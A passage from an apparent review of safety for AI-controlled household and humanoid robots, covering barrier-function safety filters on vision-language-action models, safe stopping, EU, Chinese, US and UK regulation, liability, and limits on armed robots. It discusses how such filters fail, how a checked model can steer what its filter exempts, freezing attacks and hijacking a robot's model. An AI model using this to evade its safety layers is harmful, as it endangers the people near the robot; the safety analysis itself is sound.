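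Engineers can also write a force limit as a barrier function, for example h = 140 − F, where F is the contact force in newtons. Pressing into a chest of stiffness k at speed v raises the force at the rate kv, so the condition becomes kv ≤ α(140 − F). If the robot is pressing with 100 newtons and α is 2, it may advance at only about 3 mm per second. To apply this rule, the robot must measure force quickly and distinguish a person from a mattress.

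Most filters for VLAs avoid the problem by exempting the object the robot is supposed to touch. Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the object named in the task and delete it from the map of obstacles. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person steers a humanoid remotely, and the filter ignores the object the operator has selected. The exemption permits all contact with the target, however hard. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge that a keep-out region isn't enough when the robot has to touch the hazard itself.

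Some contacts are dangerous only in combination. A metal tool can safely touch either terminal of a battery, but touching both causes a short circuit. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a filter that prevents this by intervening according to the layout of the workstation, without changing the VLA. An engineer can express such a rule as a combination of barrier functions, but only if someone already knows about the hazard.

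### Experiments with filters on VLAs

*VLSA* describes AEGIS, which its developers at Tsinghua University present as the first system to apply control barrier functions to a VLA. A vision-language model identifies the object in the scene that the robot is most likely to hit. A detector and depth cameras locate the object, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

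The team also built a test, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 of the simulated LIBERO tasks. Later studies have used or extended it, nearly always with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as the VLA.

AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, at the start of a task, so it can't follow one that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a filter that tracks every object at every step and uses the VLA's own attention to identify the target. Attention heads are parts of the network that determine which regions of the picture influence its output. One head in π0.5 reliably focused on the object the robot was about to grasp. The filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the head doesn't clearly focus on one object, the filter exempts nothing.

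AEGIS and the system by Park and colleagues guard only the gripper, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter also covers the wrist and forearm. Wilkinson and colleagues' method covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function h that is zero on every surface and positive in free space, so it doesn't have to approximate irregular shapes with ellipsoids.

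The table compares π0.5 with and without each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages of their published results across four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (*VLSA*) | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Still | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
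| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers counted collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan, for example, count any episode in which the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. When they count only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle, their collision rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%.

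The filters greatly reduce collisions, and in most of these tests the robot also completes at least as many tasks. Without a filter, the robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks its way. But on one group of tasks, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues cut the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, mainly because the VLA kept trying to pick up objects that the filter would not let it touch. When they re-ran AEGIS under their own conditions, it had about three times as many collisions as their filter but completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. Both systems completed a little over half of the tasks without a collision.

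Guarding more of the robot reduces collisions. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3% when the filter ignored the object in the gripper. A knife or hot pan carried by a household robot may well be more dangerous than any part of the robot itself.

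In theory, a filter that covers the whole robot and has a complete map should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions that remained to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. In simulation, their filter received the correct identity of each obstacle, which a robot in a home would have to work out. AEGIS's developers blame theirs on wrongly identified obstacles, poor estimates of position and size, and the unguarded parts of the arm. Their proof covers only the gripper and holds only if the ellipsoids enclose both the gripper and the obstacle.

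A few wrong identifications can also go unnoticed in an average. In one test by Agarwal and Raghunathan, a vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 episodes, and the filter guarded a different object. The same wrong phrase caused all six failures. In a fleet of robots with the same software, this would be a correlated failure of the safety system.

Tests on physical robots are still small. A tabletop arm using Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter touched a hand-carried bottle or box in 3 of 16 attempts, compared with 11 of 16 without the filter, but it completed 11 tasks instead of 13. In a test by Wilkinson and colleagues, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way of an arm putting a banana in a bowl. The arm avoided both and finished the task twice in one continuous run. The set-up needed two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around a fixed arm,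 more than a household robot is likely to carry.

### Learning the safe region

The filters above need a map of solid objects. Some researchers instead train a neural network to recognise unsafe states from pictures. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) does this for a robot that drives past a moving person. The network learns from a filter that has information the robot won't have after training, when the network uses only what the robot can observe on board.

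Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user state the safety constraint in words. This could make one filter useful in many homes. It may also work where a prompt doesn't, since they found that adding a safety constraint to a VLA's instruction can have little effect on its movements. Like ShieldVLA, their filter estimates the robot's worst future safety margin, here for the stated constraint and a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter evaluates several other actions and, from those it rates as safe, picks the one closest to the VLA's proposal.

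In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, this filter reduced violations and partly worked for constraints it had not been trained on. But its estimate of safety also comes from a trained network. An engineer can check a map to see whether the robot has located the glass correctly, but it is much harder to check why a network gave an action a high score. A learned filter therefore loses some of the independence that makes a filter useful.

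Filters can also disrupt the models they correct. AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had been in the training recordings, and the VLA then behaved erratically and could not return to its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more varied demonstrations to help a model continue its task after such an intervention, whereas constrained training aims to reduce the number of interventions needed.

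### When stopping is dangerous

The software needs a fallback for when no available command satisfies every constraint, for example when people close in on an arm from two sides. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the VLA's original command and records the event, which leaves the robot unprotected when protection matters most. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. That works for an arm that is fixed to a table and holding a light object, but other robots can hurt someone by stopping.

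A robot helping a patient from a bed to a chair carries part of the patient's weight. If it cuts the power to its motors, the patient may fall. If it locks its joints, the patient is left half-standing and their legs may give way. A humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone.

Stopping quickly can also be dangerous if the robot is carrying a pan of boiling water. If it brakes at 2 m/s², as in the earlier example, the water in a pan 24 cm across rises about 2.4 cm at the front edge, and more if it sloshes. A fairly full pan would spill towards the person the robot is trying not to hit. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to about 0.6 cm, but increases the braking distance from 0.8 m/s from 0.16 m to 0.64 m. To stop within the original 0.16 m, the robot would have to be moving at no more than 0.4 m/s. It therefore has to slow down before anyone appears, and a speed limit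 based only on the current distance to a person doesn't require that.

Engineers can instead plan in advance how the robot will stop safely. A backup control barrier function defines a state as safe only if a prepared manoeuvre could still bring the robot to a safe resting position. The robot might set the pan down on the nearest clear worktop out of a child's reach, or lower the patient back onto the bed. If the bed is 0.4 m below the patient and the robot lowers people at 0.1 m/s, the manoeuvre takes four seconds. The filter would then have to block any step that put the bed out of reach or left too little battery power for those four seconds.

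This approach makes the robot more cautious, so it may refuse to carry a patient across a wide room with nowhere for the patient to sit. An engineer must also write a manoeuvre for each kind of load, and the robot must recognise which one applies. A planned place to put the load can also become unavailable, as when a clear worktop fills up with groceries while the robot is walking towards it. The published filters for VLAs are far from doing this, and Agarwal and Raghunathan list safe fallbacks as future work.

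Other people can also trigger an emergency stop. Li and colleagues list freezing attacks, which make a robot stop acting, among the threats to VLAs. A filter that can only respond to trouble by stopping the robot could make such an attack easier on a robot that is holding someone up. A person's off switch raises the same problem. A robot supporting a patient should obey the switch but lower the patient before stopping, and bystanders need to know that this will take a few seconds.

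### Gentle movements with a violent purpose

A filter evaluates h, which depends on physical quantities such as distance, speed and force, not on the reason for a movement. A robot can slowly roll a disabled person's wheelchair out of reach without touching anyone, and h stays positive throughout. The same is true if it gently locks a door on someone who is trying to leave. These are failures of decision safety, and a tighter speed limit would not prevent them.

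The exception for the target makes this worse. If designers extended a filter that ignores whatever the operator selects to cover people, it would stop protecting any person the operator selected. Using the VLA's attention has a similar weakness, because the model being checked also determines what the filter ignores. The targets in experiments so far were objects such as bowls, so this problem didn't arise. Before using these filters on a care robot, developers would have to make sure that a person can never count as an ordinary target, and keep the force limits on even when the task involves touching someone.

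Engineers can write some contextual rules as physical limits. "Keep hot pans a metre from children" becomes h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres between the pan and the nearest child. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* cites work by Brunke and colleagues (2025) that used a map of the scene prepared beforehand to enforce rules that depend on what the objects are. The pan rule would stop the robot from putting a hot pan beside a toddler, whether the model had made a mistake or someone had told the robot to do it. But somebody has to think of each rule first, and a distance limit can't express whether a wheelchair's owner agreed to have it moved.

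Filters offer some protection against crude violence, because they apply the same limits whatever the reason for the command. If an attacker takes over a household robot's model and orders it to charge at someone, a working filter would still slow it down. This works only if the attacker can't change the filter. A manufacturer could run the filter on a separate processor that has its own sensors and that ordinary software updates can't reach, so that taking over the model wouldn't disable it. But an owner who wants to hurt someone has the robot at home and plenty of time, and might be able to remove the processor.

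## Certifying robots and deciding who pays for harm

A company that wants to sell a household humanoid in the European Union must put a CE mark on it, which declares that the product meets every EU law requiring the mark. If the robot later injures someone, a court decides who pays, and a manufacturer that broke one of those safety laws is much easier to sue.

### The route to a CE mark

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive that covers machinery sold in the EU. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, reduce them, and document both steps. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews American, British and European policy on robots and highlights some of the regulation's rules for autonomous machines. A machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.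 Someone must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe, and data about its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.

The rule about a defined task is a poor fit for general-purpose robots. A factory arm that stacks boxes has a defined task, but people buy a robot with a foundation model because they can ask it to do new tasks. The manufacturer can define the task as "housework", which rules out almost nothing, or list the permitted jobs, which makes the robot less useful.

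The regulation also addresses takeovers by banning dangerous corruption of communications. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an unofficial guide, calls this the first explicit cybersecurity requirement in machinery law. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers of connected products to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Both rules would apply to a flaw like the Bluetooth vulnerability in Unitree's robots.

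In most cases nobody outside the company has to check the robot before it goes on sale. Perlo and colleagues write that notified bodies, independent testing organisations approved by governments, test whether machines comply. But the regulation requires this only for the high-risk categories in its Annex I. These include systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. A trained person detector that triggers the robot's emergency stop might qualify. The VLA that decides where to put a hot pan probably would not, because its purpose is housework. It is also debatable whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

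A household humanoid might not count as machinery under the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules for radio equipment or low-voltage electrical goods. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is excluded for this reason. A humanoid that lifts people out of bed is unlike most household appliances, and a manufacturer could argue either way about whether it counts as one.

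### Where the AI Act now applies

The classification affects how the EU's AI Act applies. As first written, the Act, in force since August 2024, would have applied to high-risk AI in machines alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of that overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B.

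Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Radio equipment stayed in Section A, so the Act itself applies to any high-risk AI in a humanoid that counts as a household appliance, also from 2 August 2028.

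| Date | What starts to apply | Who checks the robot before sale |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market after this date | Nobody; courts apply it after an injury |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some listed categories |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer |
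| 2 August 2028 at the latest | AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | Depends on the category, as above |

Manufacturers will therefore be able to sell AI-controlled machines under the new regulation for just over 18 months before its AI requirements have to apply. Under the old timetable, the gap would have been about six months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that machinery is no longer directly covered by rules written for AI-based safety systems, whose failure can kill workers. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* replies that the same obligations will apply through a different legal route. Intertek sells testing services, but the legal text partly supports its claim, since the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. How well the Commission does this will be clear only when it publishes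 the requirements.

Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in a machine complies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must assess risks even before such standards exist, and should consider the latest science to avoid liability.

The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. In products, that generally means AI that is a safety component, or is itself the product, and that needs an outside assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being part of a regulated product isn't enough. Outside scrutiny therefore falls mainly on the systems that stop the robot, and the model that makes most of its decisions could enter homes without any independent test of whether those decisions are safe.

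### What the ISO standards cover

Laws of this kind state general goals, and manufacturers rely on technical standards for the details. If the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) come closest to covering humanoid robots.

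| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the work cells around them | Risks from moving about | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | Industrial sites | First edition 2014; Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels | Homes, public places, robots steered entirely by an operator | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

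According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on contact force for people's chests and faces. BSI, the British standards body, published the argument for the balancing standard: ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility, ISO 13482 doesn't address factories, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. A humanoid in a warehouse therefore had no safety standard of its own.

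ISO's public summary of the draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, and refers manufacturers of household robots to ISO 13482. The balancing standard will cover machines that can fall over when they lose power. This hazard is just as much of a problem in homes, but a household manufacturer could at most borrow from the standard voluntarily.

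Even the industrial version may not be finished until mid-2028. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. Novanta sells robot components, but its timetable seems the better guide because it has people in the working group. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026, which might eventually support a CE mark.

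### Three million hours without a failure

A regulator might ask for evidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, uses this threshold as the upper limit for its second-highest performance level, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required by default.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a tester who wants 95% confidence needs

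T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours

This means about 340 robots running day and night for a year (8,760 hours each) without a dangerous failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 robots, and two raise it to about 6.3 million hours, or 720 robots.

Even at that rate, 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would have about 290 dangerous failures a year.

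Engineers normally calculate an emergency stop's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts instead of running such tests, and they add a second circuit in case the first one fails. The method works because a relay wears out at a rate its maker has measured on many other relays. A VLA doesn't wear out, but it tends to make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that situation occurs in homes, which parts catalogues don't list.

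A manufacturer can reduce the burden by adding a safety filter and testing the two parts separately. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and the filter misses at most one such command in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour

A tester could support the first figure with 3,000 clean hours and the second with 3,000 staged dangerous commands, all of which the filter catches. This takes a thousandth of the hours needed to test the combined claim directly, but confidence in that claim falls to about 90%.

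The saving depends on the model and the filter failing independently. If one in ten of the model's errors has a cause that also makes the filter fail, such as a glass door that neither detects, both fail together about 0.0001 times per hour, a hundred times the limit. The calculation also leaves out gentle but harmful movements, which a filter for distance and force doesn't catch.

### When an update changes the robot

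A new version of the model may behave differently in any situation, so the old test hours may no longer count. A developer that updates its model every month and wants three million clean hours for each version would need about 4,100 test robots. If it uses a separate filter and doesn't change it, it needs only about four robots to repeat the model's 3,000 hours each month. This is a practical reason, besides security, to keep the filter out of reach of ordinary software updates.

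Robots that have been sold accumulate operating hours much faster than test robots. A fleet of 100,000 working eight hours a day would reach three million hours in under four days, but the owners' families would be living with robots whose safety was still being tested. A developer could release an update to 1,000 robots first, but they would need just over a year to reach the same total. Any realistic schedule exposes some people to risk before the evidence is complete, so part of that evidence has to come from monitoring after sale.

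According to CECheck, a machine needs a new assessment if its behaviour changes after sale beyond the limits the manufacturer assessed beforehand. Those limits can be numbers for a motor controller, but nobody has a good way to state them for a vision-language-action (VLA) model except by running a fixed set of tests before and after the update and comparing the results.

The amended AI Act has a related problem where it still applies directly. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk product before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new rules, unless it significantly changes the design. This rewards manufacturers for keeping an old model even if a newer one would be safer. The amendment's explanation doesn't specify how much a neural network has to change before the design counts as significantly changed.

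### China's plan for nine standards

China has started work on rules specifically for humanoids. On 28 February 2026, it released a framework, developed with help from more than 120 institutions and companies, for future standards in six areas, including "safety and ethics" (Xinhua, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*, 2026). In August, Xinhua reported on a draft guide that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

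On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry published plans for nine mandatory national standards, including one on ethical design. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists the others' subjects as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and the management of the machines.

None of these standards exists yet. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that officials asked for comments by 9 December on whether to start drafting. Each project then has 18 months to produce a draft. If the ministry approves the projects promptly, the drafts will be due around mid-2028, shortly before the EU's deadline for its AI requirements.

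The proposed ethics standard would require a humanoid to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, and to let users turn off its emotional mode with one touch. The robot would need explicit consent before intimate physical contact, and manufacturers could not design it to make users emotionally dependent. Global Times reports that the standard would also require encrypted storage of biometric data, irreversible erasure when an owner scraps the robot, and a tamper-proof identifier for each machine, which could help investigators trace a robot used in a crime.

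Most of these requirements concern privacy and relationships. Officials have published much less about the mechanical safety standard, which could prevent injuries such as a humanoid crushing someone's hand. The ethics standard's main drafters include the manufacturers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, alongside Peking University and a state standards institute. Manufacturers also help write ISO standards because they know the machines best, but here they would be helping to write rules that they are bound to follow.

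The science ministry's separate ethical guidelines of 30 November 2026 cover research and development and are not a mandatory product standard. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that people must always be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot. Developers may not train a companion robot to maximise how long people use it or how attached they become. Robots that keep learning need dedicated oversight, with defined points at which a person must confirm a decision.

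The guidelines also address two problems that European law leaves open or divides among several texts. Developers must repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change in how people use the robot. When several companies contribute to a robot, they must specify each company's responsibilities, according to ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. A mandatory standard with these two requirements would improve physical safety more than most of the proposed ethics rules.

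### The United States and Britain

No US federal law requires household robots to pass a safety certification before sale. Federal regulators can seek the recall of a dangerous consumer product, and companies must report serious hazards they discover. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework is voluntary. Perlo and colleagues point to a proposed federal programme, AV STEP, in which approved makers of self-driving vehicles would disclose how they trained and tested their vehicles. They would like to extend the idea to robots, but it is unclear which regulator would run a robot programme.

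Great Britain still uses machinery regulations from 2008, based on the EU's 2006 directive, and accepts the CE mark. A 2025 act allows ministers to update product rules, including for software. Northern Ireland follows EU rules on many goods, and a paper for a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly summarises the 2026 changes for machinery. The same humanoid robot may therefore have to meet different requirements in Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

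Britain has gone further with cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, legally responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. Perlo and colleagues recommend something similar for robots, but they note that lawmakers could base the car rules on a long tradition of motoring law, which home-care robots don't have.

### Which risks existing policies miss

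Perlo and colleagues rated how well US, EU and UK policies cover the risks of technologies related to AI-controlled robots. In this condensed version of their ratings, "some" means at least partial coverage and "little" means a significant lack of it.

| Risk | Conventional robots | Self-driving vehicles | Virtual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or accidental physical harm | Some | Some | Some |
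| Loss of privacy | Some | Some | Some |
| Misinformation | Some | Little | Some |
| Job losses, inequality, concentrated power | Little | Little | Little |
| Discrimination, unclear liability, lack of transparency | Some | Some | Some |
| Emotional attachment, upheaval in society | Little | Little | Little |

The physical risks are rated as relatively well covered, but the ratings are based on rules for related technologies. A rule that keeps people outside a factory robot's fence counts as coverage, although it does not protect someone who lives with a humanoid. Perlo and colleagues argue that nobody has a suitable process for certifying robots that move freely through homes and schools, and that laboratories used to testing locks and materials cannot be expected to provide one.

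One proposal would make certification mandatory, with stricter tests for riskier uses. Each robot would come with a document stating how its developers trained it, how it scored on safety tests and where it is meant to work. A public laboratory or private auditors would check these claims. Robots would also carry a "black box" that records what the sensors detected, and if possible the robot's reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. Its proponents concede that such recordings would give hackers another target.

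Some of these rules and standards have changed since 2025. Perlo and colleagues criticized the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for creating tangled requirements, but the 2026 amendment has removed much of the overlap. They also called it contradictory that one law requires safety records to be kept for a year and the other for at least six months. Keeping records for a year would always have satisfied both laws, and the Commission must now align the requirements anyway. ISO announced plans for a humanoid robot standard in May 2025 and now has a draft, which covers only industrial sites.

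Safety tests have advanced further than the law. EmbodiSafety and ASIMOV-2.0 measure some of what Perlo and colleagues wanted measured, but none of the EU, the US or the UK requires household robots to pass them. All three had almost nothing on emotional attachment, and the most concrete proposals on it now come from China.

### Who pays for one injury

Suppose a humanoid robot in a German home puts a pan of boiling water on a low table and scalds a neighbour's child. One company developed the model, another built the robot, and a local integrator installed it and connected it to cameras in the house. The robot was following the owner's instruction. The family's losses come to €300,000.

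For a robot put on the market after 9 December 2026, the family can rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, as written into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so the family has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Software now counts as a product, so the model's developer can be liable as well as the company that built the robot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer, which matters because Chinese firms ship nearly all humanoids.

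The final division depends on what went wrong.

| What investigators find | Who is likely to bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The model detected the child and still chose the low table | Developer and manufacturer |
| The manufacturer's camera could not see low objects | Manufacturer |
| The integrator switched off child detection without the manufacturer's approval | Integrator, if this was a substantial modification |
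| The owner had refused a safety update that would have prevented the accident | Possibly the owner, for negligence under national law |
| A stranger took over the robot through a security flaw | Manufacturer, and the stranger if police find them |

In the last case, the manufacturer can't reduce its payment to the family by blaming the attacker, since the defect helped cause the harm. An owner who deliberately told the robot to scald the child would be liable like anyone else who uses a tool to hurt someone. The manufacturer might still have to pay part of the compensation if a court decided that people are entitled to expect a household robot to refuse.

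When several companies are liable for the same harm, the family can claim the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a court attributes 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the manufacturer and 10% to the integrator. The family collects the full €300,000 from the manufacturer, which then tries to recover €180,000 from the developer and €30,000 from the integrator. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer may have to bear €270,000 itself. This risk gives the manufacturer a strong reason to check the developer's finances and tests before buying a model.

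The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds the software into a robot remains liable for the result. A small robot company that uses a free model may therefore bear the entire risk of a system it did not train and can't fully inspect.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that responsibility is hard to assign because a model or cloud provider may control such robots while the effects appear wherever the robots work. The directive partly solves this for injuries. The family can sue the company whose name is on the robot without knowing which layer of the software failed, and that company can then pursue its suppliers.

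The family still has to show that the robot was defective, which is difficult when the evidence lies in the parameters of a neural network. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The presumption based on safety rules will be less useful until the AI requirements for machinery apply, because violations of those requirements won't count before then.

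In most EU countries, manufacturers also have a defence against liability if they can show that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Published safety tests weaken this defence. If researchers had spent years testing models on similar household hazards, a company whose robot puts hot pans next to children would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

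Perlo and colleagues describe another arrangement, from German traffic law, under which the "keeper" of a highly automated vehicle is strictly liable for injuries. They object that this ignores the manufacturer, the company that updates the software and the operator. But drivers in Germany must have insurance, so a victim gets money quickly and the insurer can then pursue whoever caused the accident. Compulsory insurance for household humanoids could work the same way, and the premiums would put a price on the risk for owners. Insurers would have little data for setting the first premiums, and they would probably ask for the test results that regulators don't yet require.

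## Restricting armed robots and the trade in capable robots

Certification covers a robot as its manufacturer sells it, but an owner can still attach a gun afterwards, and an army can buy thousands of them. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed limits on weapons, capabilities and published software. The United States and China have gone further and restricted trade in the robots. These trade rules are the most firmly enforced, but most of them have little to do with violence.

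### The manufacturers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots, meaning mobile machines that owners can put to many uses. The companies promised not to arm such robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They also asked governments to regulate the practice, but did not object to technology that states already use for defence and policing.

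Each company enforces the promise on itself. Righetti and Boulanin describe how a firm can ban arming its robots in its terms of use, as Boston Dynamics has done. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can refuse software updates, blacklist the customer or sue. These penalties matter to a police force that wants ten years of support, but not to a gang that needs the robot for one night.

Unitree's record since 2022 is the most disputed. In May 2024, Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Observers thought the robot looked like a Unitree model, but the company denied selling to the military. The US government has since flagged Unitree for suspected links to the Chinese military and barred it from defence contracts, according to Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*, which cites CNN. This does not prove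 that Unitree broke its promise, since anyone can buy one of its robots and add a gun.

Other companies never signed, including Ghost Robotics, an American firm that sells four-legged robots to armed forces. A partner company exhibited one fitted with a rifle in 2021. Outsiders also have no reliable way to check whether the signatories comply. For example, the public still doesn't know whether a signatory built the armed robot dogs that Salvadoran troops took to Haiti.

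### Laws on armed robots outside war

Since 2018, US federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation authority approves, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The rule doesn't cover machines that walk or drive. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 with Boston Dynamics' support would have banned arming those too, with exceptions for the military and for bomb disposal, but it did not pass in that session.

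California requires local elected officials to approve police use of military equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles. Under this law, San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would work. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. Without such a law, a police chief can decide alone to kill with a robot, as happened in Dallas in 2016.

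Most of these rules cover weapons attached to a robot, which suits robot dogs because they can't hold a rifle by themselves. But a humanoid with working hands can pick up a kitchen knife without being modified. The Massachusetts bill would have partly closed this gap by also banning the use of a robot to threaten or restrain people. Ordinary assault laws already apply to a person who uses a robot to injure someone, but only after the injury has happened.

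### The United Nations talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. They agreed on some general principles in 2019, but Righetti and Boulanin found them still widely divided in 2025 over what to prohibit. The negotiators' latest mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. A new protocol would take effect only six months after its 20th ratification, so no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force at the end of 2026.

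Such a treaty would cover only some armed robots. The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover Ukraine's gun-carrying ground vehicles at Dobropillya, which people steered. The convention also applies only to armed conflict, which leaves police forces, criminals and violent partners to national law.

### RAND's proposals for civilian robots

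Vermeer and colleagues, who worry mainly about hijacked fleets, would limit in advance what a robot can do. They borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity, because an attacker can't misuse a function that the device doesn't have. Designers would include only the sensors, motors and computing power that the job requires, and regulators would expect a reason for every addition. A robot that never has to pick anything up, for example, would have no arms.

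They would also limit speed, range of motion and force according to the job. A gardening robot could be made too slow to do much harm when it runs into someone, and a care robot's grip could be made too weak to pinch the person it is lifting. These limits stop an attacker only if they are part of the hardware, because someone who controls the software can raise a limit stored there but can't make a weak motor stronger.

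Under another proposal, robots would accept software updates only while standing still and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent glitches mid-task and make it harder to tamper with a robot by radio. Vermeer and colleagues would also ban wireless reception except from authorised sources, which would address the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. But the charging station would still get its updates from the manufacturer, so the rule wouldn't stop an attacker who can sign an update.

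The same proposals would require robots to have several kinds of receiver. One would let authorised people steer a malfunctioning robot away from danger over an encrypted channel. Another would pick up signals that keep robots out of places such as oil depots. A third would trigger a safe shutdown, in which the robot first avoids people, then critical infrastructure, and finally moves somewhere it can wait for repair. Each receiver would also give attackers another possible way into the robot, and an owner who wants to hurt someone could disconnect the receivers.

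Finally, Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilian robots from carrying weapons. They would also ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) from running a robot's controller, or from writing one without human approval. Robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing for AGI might be illegal in sensitive places. Even a robot vacuum cleaner would be banned from the Oval Office, because the risk of spying far outweighs the labour it saves. Experts don't agree on a definition of AGI, so a developer could avoid the AGI rules by describing its model as specialised.

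### What the restrictions would cost

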